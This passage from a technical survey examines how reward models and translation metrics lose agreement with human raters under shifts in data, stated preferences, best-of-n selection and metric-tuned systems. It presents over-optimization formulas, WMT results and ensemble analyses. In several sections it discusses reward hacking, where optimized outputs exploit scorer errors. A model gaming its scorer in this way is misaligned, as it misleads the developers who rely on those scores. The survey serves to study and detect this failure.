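Weak labels lower scores by about 1 point whether or not the dataset changes, and ANCHOR recovers most of that. It does not reduce the loss from moving to another dataset, which is about the same in all three rows for large models. Students without ANCHOR beat their teachers in 22 of 24 transfers, and their average lead was larger on other datasets (2.4 points) than on the original one (1.2), so "fail to transfer" is too strong a description of them.

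The evidence that drift is the cause is mixed. ANCHOR's students stay closer to the original model, but the students that stayed closest, with λ at 0.01, were less accurate. Le and colleagues froze the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a simple linear classifier to their vectors. With ANCHOR, the classifier's accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0% on Anthropic Helpful, but also from 71.1% to 75.2% on HelpSteer3 itself. If the main problem were that students specialized too much in the source data, the gain on HelpSteer3 should have been smaller. ANCHOR may simply prevent the student from fitting its teacher's mistakes.

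The gains carry over to choosing between responses. When the Llama reward models picked one of four UltraFeedback responses, ANCHOR raised the share of correct picks by 2.2 points on average and helped both with and without a change of dataset.

A weak teacher may also have to label data unlike its own training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained small models on choices about helpfulness and had them label choices about harmlessness for a larger model. In a related image test, the larger model ended up less accurate than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. Their method, RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns during training how much weight to give each. Without access to the right answers, it usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, and it improved on the best alternative by 33% in the preference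 experiments. This kind of shift matters in practice wherever models supply the labels, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback.

### When the prompt states what the user wants

A reward model can't account for a new group of users' preference for brief answers without information about that preference. But if the prompt makes the preference clear, a good reward model should adapt without further training.

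*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, such as how formal, technical or detailed they are. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes it the best choice. In one set, the responses explain what armed robbery is. The short, formal definition is best for a prompt from someone drafting legal documents, while the chatty, detailed one is best for a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

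Each response is the right choice for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a scorer that ignores the prompt gets exactly 25% when it picks from four responses and 50% when it compares pairs. Favoring long or formal answers regardless of the prompt therefore doesn't improve the score, which makes this test much harder to pass with shortcuts than most reward-model tests.

| Scorer | Best of four | Pairs |
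|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 49.3 | 69.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of "yes" | 43.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 39.3 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 31.1 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, score from 1 to 10 | 20.0 | 43.8 |

The best of the 24 scorers picks the right response out of four 49.27% of the time, nearly twice the chance level. The difficulty mostly reflects the number of choices, although Zhou and Li treat it as a bigger challenge than the pairwise result suggests. A scorer with normally distributed errors that gets 70% of pairs right would pick the best of four about 47% of the time.

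The 7-billion-parameter judge that rates responses from 1 to 10 performs below chance because it often gives several responses the same rating, and the test counts a tie as a failure.

Zhou and Li also measured how often a scorer ranks the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B does so 58% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 16%. A consistent scorer can still be inaccurate, because one that ignores the prompt will rank the responses the same way for every wording. The implicit reward model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, keeps the same order more than 55% of the time, but its accuracy is not far above chance. Its explicit counterpart, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, is both more consistent and more accurate.

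RMGAP has no baseline test on a single, familiar preference, so it doesn't measure in-distribution accuracy or how much accuracy drops out of distribution. The result shows that reward models are poor at adjusting to stated preferences, but not that they were better on the preferences in their training data.

### Noisy and contested labels

Low accuracy may only mean that the labels are unreliable. Suppose a test has the wrong label on a share e of its pairs, chosen at random, and a reward model ranks a share a of the pairs correctly. Its measured accuracy is

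measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If e is 0.3, even a perfect reward model scores 70%. The same model would therefore score differently on two tests with different amounts of noise.

This objection is weak against experiments that keep the labels fixed. LeVine and colleagues used the same human choices before and after translation, and each row of the dataset comparison uses one test set. Random label errors make a real loss look smaller, because they multiply the difference between two models' accuracies by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. On Anthropic Helpful, models trained on the same data score 72.0% and models trained on other data score 61.8%. If the first group's true accuracy were 100%, e would be 0.28 and the second group's true accuracy would be about 77%. The real loss would then be 23 points instead of the measured 10.

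Labels may be less noisy than reward models' scores suggest. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic's data. With the text alone, none reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. Oprea and Bâra attribute the low scores partly to subjective and inconsistent labels. But the best model reached 0.84 when they added four simple measurements, including length and whether the response is a refusal, so label noise did not cap the score at 0.74.

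For RMGAP the objection is harder to dismiss. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking. People inspected a random 20% of the sets, but Zhou and Li report no human accuracy. The two best scorers, a prompted model with 235 billion parameters and a trained one with 8 billion, also reach almost the same accuracy, as would happen if bad labels limited their scores. If both get the same items wrong in the same way, the labels on those items are worth rechecking. The labels in Zhang and colleagues' cultural test have better support, because annotators agreed more than 80% of the time in a sample from each culture.

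Labels can differ because raters have different preferences, not only because of noise. HelpSteer3's annotators may have wanted something different from what Anthropic's raters wanted. If so, a model trained on HelpSteer3 could predict its own raters' preferences correctly and still score badly on Anthropic Helpful. Both groups would have to judge the same pairs to show how much of the 10-point loss comes from this disagreement.

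### Larger, generative and reasoning models

Larger models lose somewhat less. In Le and colleagues' experiments with original labels, the small teachers lost 6.6 points on other datasets and the 8-billion-parameter models lost 5.2. But size is a weak predictor across different reward models. On the cultural test, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM lost 7 points outside English and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model lost 3, though their training data also differed.

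Prompted judges, one kind of generative reward model, lose less accuracy in other languages. They have no such advantage on RMGAP, where an 8-billion-parameter trained model matches the 235-billion-parameter judge and gives far steadier rankings. Among the judges, larger models do better. When asked to rank all four responses, Qwen3-8B identifies the right one 33.7% of the time and Qwen3-235B 49.3%.

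Prompted judges may do better in other languages because nobody has fine-tuned them on a narrow set of preferences, or because they are usually much larger. The generative format is probably not the reason. Razin and colleagues also trained a generative reward model, which scores a response by the probability it gives to "Yes" as the answer to whether the response is good. Their main conclusions about standard reward models held for it too.

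Reasoning before giving a verdict has made little difference so far. On the cultural test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.7% and DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, scored 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training a generative reward model to write criteria suited to the culture before comparing the responses. Training a model to work out whose standards apply may help more than general reasoning ability.

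## Outputs selected or trained to score well

A scorer's inputs can differ from the text developers tested it on even when the subject, language and users stay the same. This happens when developers generate several outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, or train a model to produce outputs that score higher. Both methods favor outputs that the scorer mistakenly rates too highly, so its errors partly determine how the text differs.

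### How selection collects a scorer's mistakes

An output usually gets the top score partly because it is good and partly because the scorer overrates it. Suppose a model's answers to a prompt have an average quality of 70 with a standard deviation of 5. The scorer adds a random error to each answer's quality, and the standard deviation of these errors is also 5. The errors average 0, so the scorer is unbiased over all answers.

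The highest-scoring of n answers scores, on average, 70 + m × √(5² + 5²), where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.77 for n = 16). Because quality and error have the same variance, each accounts for half of the average excess over 70.

| Answers generated | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Winner's true quality if 1 answer in 200 has a hidden flaw |
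|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| 4 | 77.3 | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| 16 | 82.5 | 76.2 | 74.2 |
| 64 | 86.6 | 78.3 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 92.9 | 81.5 | 50.2 |

With ordinary noise, quality keeps rising, but the score rises twice as fast. The scorer overrates the highest-scoring of 16 answers by 6.2 points on average, although it does not overrate answers in general.

In the last column, one answer in 200 has a true quality of only 50 but scores higher than any sound answer, like the overrated nonsense in the earlier translation example. As the pool grows, the winner's score only goes up, but its true quality rises at first and then falls below where it started, because larger pools are likely to contain one of these flawed answers. Researchers call this over-optimization.

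Whether quality eventually falls therefore depends on how bad the scorer's most overrated outputs are and how often the model produces them. Training against the scorer can make them more frequent.

### Two ways to choose a translation with a metric

Translation researchers have checked this kind of selection with professional raters. The simpler method is quality estimation (QE) reranking:

1. Sample n translations of the source from a translation model.
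2. Score each one against the source with a metric that needs no reference, and keep the highest.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that does need a reference, and lets the samples stand in for it:

1. Sample n translations of the source.
2. Score each one with every sample in turn as its reference, and keep the one with the highest average score.

Reranking 1,000 samples takes 1,000 scores, while MBR decoding takes a million. The extra comparisons offer some protection against nonsensical outputs, which rarely resemble the other samples, but not against mistakes that many samples share.

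Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, compared MBR decoding with beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. They drew 1,000 samples per source, and professional translators marked the errors. These are the English–German results, where a lower penalty is better:

| Method | BLEU | BLEURT | Human penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
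| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

Selecting translations with BLEURT, a learned metric, clearly improved quality but lowered BLEU by up to 9 points, so a surface metric like BLEU can badly underrate translations chosen by a learned metric. Selecting with YiSi, an embedding metric, raised the YiSi score slightly, from 85.3 to 86.0, but raters found more errors than with beam search.

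QE reranking did worse. On a separate scale from 0 to 6, human raters gave beam search 4.47 and MBR decoding with BLEURT 4.67, while they gave reranking with two versions of COMET-QE 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the reranked translations had nothing to do with the source. MBR decoding would probably have avoided many of these.

Freitag and colleagues found a weakness in MBR decoding when they repeated the test with a smaller translation model. The BLEURT score rose from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human score fell from 4.31 to 3.55. A weaker model produces more bad translations that the metric overrates, and its translations are worse stand-ins for reference translations.

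### One metric or several

Three years later, selection with a single metric no longer helped much. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations per source from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used many different metrics to select among them. They compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. Raters marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, and the same rater marked every version of a segment.

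Averaged over 14 language pairs, MBR decoding with MetricX cut the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66. It also raised the xCOMET-XXL score, which was not used in the selection, from 82.3 to 85.5. But the raters found that MBR decoding with any single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. On Chinese–English, the MetricX selections had significantly more errors than the greedy translations.

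The selected translations often read better but were less accurate. In Chinese–English user reviews, selection with MetricX reduced the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one Chinese text, a seller has not shipped an item yet but can ship it in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both selected an English version in which the item is out of stock. MBR decoding with MetricX never uses the source, so it can't detect an invented detail that appears in many of the samples.

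Unfamiliar subjects do not seem to be the cause. Kovacs and colleagues expected selection to do the most harm on speech and social media posts, which are rare in the metrics' training data, but they found no clear pattern. On English–German, selection with MetricX raised the penalty on news from 1.95 to 3.47 and lowered it on speech from 3.59 to 3.37, but neither change was statistically significant.

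Combining metrics worked better. The researchers ranked the 128 translations under several learned, embedding and surface metrics, then chose the one with the best average rank. Its translations had significantly fewer errors than the greedy ones overall, and it was the best system in five of the six language pairs. In the seller example, COMET-22 and COMETKiwi gave the false version a lower score than the greedy translation, so they could outvote the two metrics that overrated it. Averaging removes only the mistakes that the metrics do not share. (Disagreement among them can also serve as a warning.)

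Better translation models may explain the contrast with 2021. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent and had fewer errors than the human references, so selecting for fluency could add little. The raters also did not assess selection with BLEURT alone, the method that had worked in 2021. Only one person rated each translation, so small differences are uncertain.

### Metric interference

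In this experiment, a developer who selected translations with MetricX and checked them with xCOMET would have reported an improvement that raters did not see. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference, which means using the same or a related metric both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct when developers use the metric to choose among finished translations, and indirect when they use it in training the translation model, for example to filter training data or as a reward.

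Indirect interference can be mild. Pombal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. Choosing the examples with COMETKiwi instead of at random improved every metric for English–Chinese, including chrF, which rose from 24.4 to 26.6. The model probably did improve, though its gains on the learned metrics may be inflated.

MBR decoding had a less consistent effect. Using COMET to select from 20 English–Chinese translations by the model Tower-v2-7B raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8 and BLEURT from 72.9 to 72.6.

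To see how interference affects individual scores, they compared MBR decoding with an ordinary improvement, replacing the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with a 70-billion-parameter one. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of translations with the larger model, and on about 63% with MBR decoding. With MBR decoding, COMET rose while chrF fell on roughly a third of translations, and even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET, but less.

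A fall in chrF does not prove that the translations got worse, since BLEU also fell in 2021 when raters saw an improvement. Human scores are more convincing evidence. In WMT's 2024 English–Chinese data, COMET overrated a Tower system that used COMET for MBR decoding, compared with human judgments. That system came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics but not in the human evaluation.

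Switching to another metric did not solve the problem. On comparisons between this Tower system and the others, soft pairwise accuracy was 0.828 for COMET, 0.822 for MetricX, 0.820 for xCOMET and 0.596 for chrF. Related metrics share some of COMET's bias, while chrF was inaccurate for other reasons.

Pombal and colleagues therefore tried to correct COMET's scores. Their method, MINTADJUST, learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores, using translations that COMET did not select, and replaces the inflated COMET scores with these predictions. The basic version scored 0.828 on all comparisons, no better than COMET, and 0.685 on comparisons with the strongest systems, where COMET scored 0.678. Another version reached 0.866, but it was the best of 18 that the researchers tried on the same test data, so selection may have inflated that figure too.

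### Tuned systems in the 2025 results

Interference can also distort tests of the metrics themselves. WMT's 2025 round included translation systems tuned on automatic metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that some teams used the prompted judge GEMBA-ESA as a reward model, although the organizers had included it partly to counter bias towards systems that rerank their output.

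For most languages, the preliminary ranking combined learned metrics with prompted judges. On Egyptian Arabic, the two methods gave sharply different results for the top system, Shy-hunyuan-MT. It scored 0.388 on xCOMET and 0.658 on COMETKiwi, compared with 0.267 and 0.552 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 75.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.5. Tuning a system on learned metrics would produce this pattern, but so would a system that wrote good Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian.

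Systems with inflated scores were also more likely to reach the human evaluation, and metric scores differ most from human judgments on these systems.

Lavie and colleagues estimated the effect by recalculating system-level agreement without the systems likely to have been tuned on metrics. They kept mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Scorer | Kind | All systems | Likely untuned systems |
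|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| YiSi-1 | embedding metric | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | surface metric | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | learned metric | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | learned metric | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | learned, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |

COMET-22 improved by 0.06 while chrF barely changed, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.080 to 0.016. Tuned systems could therefore account for about four-fifths of COMET-22's system-level deficit. COMET-22 still trails chrF, however, and the recalculation does not cover its smaller deficit on individual segments.

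Removing systems also changes which comparisons the test contains, but if that had made the test easier in general, chrF and YiSi-1 should have risen too. The sentinel gained a lot, even though developers have no reason to tune a system on a metric that ignores the source. Like COMET-22, the sentinel was trained on WMT ratings, so the tuned systems' translations probably had features that both metrics had learned to associate with high ratings.

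### Translations that a metric chose in 2026

The 2026 round provides a large human test of metric selection. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) built substitutes for human references in 16 language pairs, ten of which needed them. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under up to five prompts each, producing up to 26 candidates per document.

The researchers first ranked the candidates by MetricX-24 and COMETKiwi and chose the one with the best average rank. For about 145 documents, that candidate was in the wrong language, mostly Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Using two metrics did not help because both overrated fluent text in the wrong language. An MBR-style comparison of the top three candidates only reduced the problem, since several candidates could be in the same wrong language. The final version used MetricX-24 alone and penalized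 text that a language identifier placed in the wrong language, which removed all the wrong-language documents.

WMT's raters then scored the chosen translations and those of the competing systems from 0 to 100. The chosen translations averaged 81.4 on segments where the selector had picked a candidate from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 82.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry. They averaged 65.2 where it had picked one from an open model, while Gemini's entry scored 82.5. Gemini's nearly constant score suggests that the second group of texts was no harder to translate.

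MetricX gave TranslateGemma, an open translation model, the best average error score of the seven models, at 4.63 compared with 5.06 for GPT-5.5. But when TranslateGemma's candidates won the selection, raters gave them an average of 54, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5's winners. These human scores cover only the winners, so they are weak evidence of TranslateGemma's typical quality. Kanojia and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned some of the candidate models on the same families of metrics. If so, selection would have added to a bias that training had already created.

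By one estimate, always keeping a GPT-5.5 or Gemini candidate would have raised the overall human score from about 76 to 81. So when candidates come from both strong and weak models, choosing among them with a metric can work less well than always choosing one from a strong model.

Better scorers can choose better translations from such a pool. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) took eight random translations of each source from the 2025 data and checked how often a scorer picked the one that people rated highest. On English–Russian, the QE metrics did little better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, while the LLM judges Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, which compared the translations in pairs, succeeded 36–37% of the time. On English–Chinese, the best judge reached 22% and the best metric 18%, a difference that could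 easily be chance with 198 texts. However, the judges ranked all eight Chinese translations much better than the metrics did, with a Kendall's tau of up to 0.23 compared with 0.05.

### The gold-model experiments

Reward-model researchers have traced over-optimization step by step, but mostly without human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

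The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels and optimized a language model against each proxy. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could track both the proxy score and the "true" score throughout optimization.

They measured optimization by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

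KL = average of ln(probability of an answer after optimization / its probability before)

The average is over answers from the optimized model. For best-of-n, the result depends only on n. Let F be the share of the original model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Selection multiplies that answer's probability by n × Fⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln F over the winners. That average is −1/n, which gives

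KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula assumes that no answers tie. For best-of-16, KL = ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84. Gao and colleagues measured distance as d = √KL, which is 1.35 here. This distance grows very slowly with n, reaching only 2.43 for best-of-1,000.

Two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × d.

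With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.3 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 0.83 when d = 1.67, or about 43 answers. Best-of-16 already achieves most of that gain, at 0.80, while best-of-1,000 achieves only 0.66. Going far beyond the peak therefore wastes computation and lowers quality.

For the scorer with ordinary noise at the start of this section, the winner's quality rose by 4.6 to 4.7 points per unit of d at every n in the table, so b is roughly zero. Random noise of constant size would reduce a but would not make quality fall. A clearly positive b means the scorer does worse on more extreme outputs.

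Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more training labels gave higher gold scores. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization under both methods. Penalizing KL divergence during training did not improve the gold score at a given distance. The formulas are empirical fits, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be exact near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

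The larger weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model. If it shares a proxy's bias, such as a preference for long answers, exploiting that bias raises the gold score. The interference experiments suggest that this matters, since selecting outputs with one learned metric inflated the scores of others. The gold curve could then peak later than a curve of human ratings would. But the gold model may also have quirks that human raters don't share and that a small proxy fails to learn, which would make the decline look too steep.

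### Human ratings on the same scale

Human ratings from some translation experiments can check parts of the best-of-n curve. One of the strongest experiments is *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025), which drew 1,024 translations per source from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and kept the one that COMETKiwi scored highest. Bilingual raters scored 50 English–Japanese segments for each model size. Selection raised their average score at every size, from 45.7 to 62.2 out of 100 for the smallest model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest.

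The table places this result beside the earlier tests of QE reranking.

| Study | Metric used to select | n | d | Compared with | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | COMET-QE (2021) | 1,000 | 2.43 | beam search | worse, 4.47 → 3.44 out of 6 |
| Kovacs and colleagues | MetricX-QE | 128 | 1.96 | greedy decoding | no general improvement |
| Tan and colleagues | COMETKiwi | 1,024 | 2.44 | one random sample | better, by 5 to 23 points out of 100 |

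The distance d does not predict these outcomes, and the baselines are one likely reason. A random sample is usually worse than a greedy translation, so part of the gain Tan and colleagues found may come from avoiding unlucky samples, which greedy decoding also does without a metric. Random sampling is the right baseline for testing the formula, since d measures the distance from it, but greedy decoding is a better baseline for deciding whether to use a metric at all.

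Two points on the curve are enough to give a lower bound on where the peak lies. Under the best-of-n formula, a gain at d = 2.44 (n = 1,024) requires a/b to be greater than 2.44, which puts the peak beyond d = 1.22, or about best-of-11. The peak could still lie well below 1,024 samples. Human scores at several values of n between 1 and 1,024 would show whether it does.

Selection may do harm when the translation models handle a language poorly. On English–Icelandic, learned metrics rose steadily as Tan and colleagues increased n, but BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest. The selected translations often mixed in unrelated languages such as Chinese. Nobody rated the Icelandic output. Surface metrics sometimes penalize unusual wording unfairly, but mixing languages is a more obvious fault.

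In a small comparison with reinforcement learning in the same study, Tan and colleagues reproduced MT-Zero-R1, which trains Qwen2.5 models with a larger version of COMETKiwi as the reward. On English–Chinese, the 7-billion-parameter version scored higher than an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size on xCOMET (78.0 against 73.6) but much lower on BLEU (27.8 against 35.2). The 3-billion-parameter version scored lower than its ordinary counterpart on all five metrics, three of which are learned. There were no human ratings, so the 7-billion result could be a real improvement expressed in unusual wording, metric interference or a mixture of the two. The 3-billion result is harder to interpret as an improvement.

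The evidence from the two fields has complementary gaps. Translation researchers have real human ratings, but mostly for selection among existing samples, which can shift the output only slightly from what the model already produces. Gao and colleagues studied both selection and much stronger training, but they measured quality with a synthetic standard. Stiennon and colleagues' study of summaries is an important exception, because human labellers confirmed that strong training against a reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

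The translation results are good reason to distrust an improvement that only related scorers confirm. Developers can't use them to decide how long to train against a reward model, because when quality peaks depends on the scorer, the model and the training method. The constants a and b from a gold-model experiment would be a safer guide if people also rated outputs from several points in the same training run.

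## Which signs predict a loss of agreement with people

In most of the studies so far, researchers learned that a scorer had failed by asking people to rate the new texts. Someone about to use a scorer on new material needs a warning before paying for those ratings. Forecasting a failure is much harder than explaining one afterwards. The forecast has to rely on something measurable without new ratings, and it shouldn't predict failure when the scorer is working well.

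### Distance from the training data

Shared vocabulary is the simplest measure of distance between domains. Medical abstracts overlapped with WMT text nearly as much as news did, so this measure would have been almost no help in predicting COMET's loss of agreement with people on those abstracts.

Newer measures use the scorer's internal vectors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vector that one layer of a reward model produces for a response. The network is trained on ordinary responses from the language model in use, so it predicts the vectors for those well and for unusual ones badly. The prediction error serves as a measure of distance from ordinary responses, and the method lowers the reward when the error is large. Training requires prompts but no human labels, and detection of unusual responses was fairly robust to the choice of prompts.

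This should work best for finding one strange response among many normal ones. If a new language model writes in a way that is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, the second network will learn from those responses and treat them as normal.

Distance from the training data is also a poor predictor of lost accuracy. *Generalization Analogies* found that reward models performed well under some extreme changes but failed under small ones that made a shortcut they relied on stop working. Developers can use distance to help decide which texts to have people check, but not to estimate how much accuracy a model has lost.

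### Disagreement among scorers

If several scorers give the same response very different scores, at least one of them must be wrong. Developers can measure this disagreement without labels by putting the scores on a common scale and calculating their variance.

Researchers first used ensembles, or groups of reward models, to limit over-optimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several models' scores often helps. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles built on separately pre-trained language models generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Both beat a single reward model, but neither stopped the language model from exploiting errors that all the members made.

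Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out why shared errors are so hard to detect. Suppose each of J scorers makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two scorers correlate at ρ. If the scorers have no other differences in how they treat a prompt, then

error variance of the average score = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

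For five scorers with σ² = 1, these formulas give:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The scorers disagree least with each other when their average is least accurate. Adding more scorers helps little, because if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the error variance of the average can't fall below 60% of a single scorer's.

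Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that every scorer shares. If five scorers all give a padded answer 80, its true quality may be 80, or it may be 70 with every scorer overrating padding by 10 points. Only outside information can separate the two cases, because the scores are the same in both. A stronger model is an imperfect source of that information, since random noise in its scores looks exactly like an error the other scorers share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside checks with unrelated errors, such as a program that verifies answers and a judge from outside the ensemble.

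Disagreement between models has also predicted errors poorly. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which the uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of reward models were only weakly related to the ensemble's errors. Using those estimates to choose which examples people should label worked no better than choosing at random.

Translation metrics also share errors. For example, MetricX-24 and COMETKiwi both overrated fluent text in the wrong language. Agreement among related scorers is therefore only weak evidence that their scores are right, though strong disagreement is a good reason to check a text.

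### A learned scorer and a simpler metric moving apart

COMET and chrF tend to make different mistakes, so comparing them partly avoids the problem of shared errors. The warning sign is a change to a translation system that raises its COMET score but lowers its chrF score.

A gap between the metrics often appeared when Pombal and colleagues selected translations with COMET. But a gap can also appear when translations improve. In Freitag and colleagues' 2021 experiment, BLEU fell while professional translators found fewer errors. A gap is better evidence that the output has changed in an unusual way than that it has become worse.

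A text's length and subject may help predict which metric to trust. *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues, 2026) grouped source sentences by meaning and fitted a separate combination of metrics for each group. The groups differed mainly in length and subject. BLEU was the most useful metric for very short segments, MetricX-24 for news and COMET for long literary passages.

These differences did not lead to better scores on new data. Zhang and colleagues trained on WMT ratings from 2021 to 2024 and tested on 2025. Their best type of combination, a small neural network trained separately for each language pair, reached a segment-level accuracy of 0.576 with or without groups. A rule for choosing between metrics can itself fail out of domain. A simple weighted sum, fitted once for all the language pairs, scored 0.373 at the system level, compared with 0.633 for COMET-22 alone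 and about 0.5 for guessing.

When there is no reference text for computing chrF, developers can compare a reward model with a simple measure such as length, which requires no labels. If a gain in reward nearly disappears among answers of similar length, as it did for Singhal and colleagues on WebGPT, the language model has probably learned to write longer answers rather than better ones.

### Confidence and calibration

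Calculating a scorer's calibration error requires labels, because the error depends on accuracy. Until developers have labels, they have only the scorer's confidence to go on. If a reward model stayed well calibrated on new text, its average confidence would equal its accuracy there, and a drop in confidence would be a reliable warning that accuracy had fallen.

LeVine and colleagues' test with translated summaries shows why this is unsafe, since accuracy fell while confidence hardly changed.

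*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) found a related problem in process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the final answer. The correct score for a step is the probability that a language model continuing from there will solve the problem. The reward model's errors centred on zero for familiar mathematics problems but were much larger for geometry problems from a dataset outside its training data.

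A second source of error was the language model that had to finish the solutions. When it was weaker, the scores were too high, especially on unfamiliar problems. A score can therefore be right for one language model and too high for another. These experiments measure success at solving problems, so they are only indirect evidence about agreement with people.

### Accuracy on the texts in use

A scorer's average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of text. Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, propose measuring it separately for the systems or the range of quality that matters to the user. Their method doesn't require human preferences:

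1. Collect outputs from one system or quality range.
2. Damage each output, for example by deleting a word, swapping two words or asking a language model to introduce an error.
3. Calculate how often the metric scores the original above the damaged version.

For translation, every metric's accuracy differed significantly between systems, and the ranking of the metrics changed too. Accuracy was lowest on poor translations and rose almost steadily with quality.

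Some of that trend may come from the test. Deleting a word from a good translation almost always makes it worse, but deleting one from nonsense may make no difference. The test would still label the damaged version as worse, so the metric's low accuracy would partly reflect bad labels.

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested whether artificially damaged texts can replace human ratings when choosing a metric. They asked language models to rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. They then ranked metrics by how well each metric's scores followed the damage levels, and compared that ranking with one based on human ratings.

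On question answering, the two rankings correlated at more than 0.9 in several settings. On English–Czech translation the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.49, depending on the model and prompt, and on summarization it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83. On Czech–Ukrainian translation it reached 0.95, partly because the default version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters and so clearly failed in both rankings. Artificial damage can expose a broken metric, but it is an unreliable way to choose between reasonable ones.

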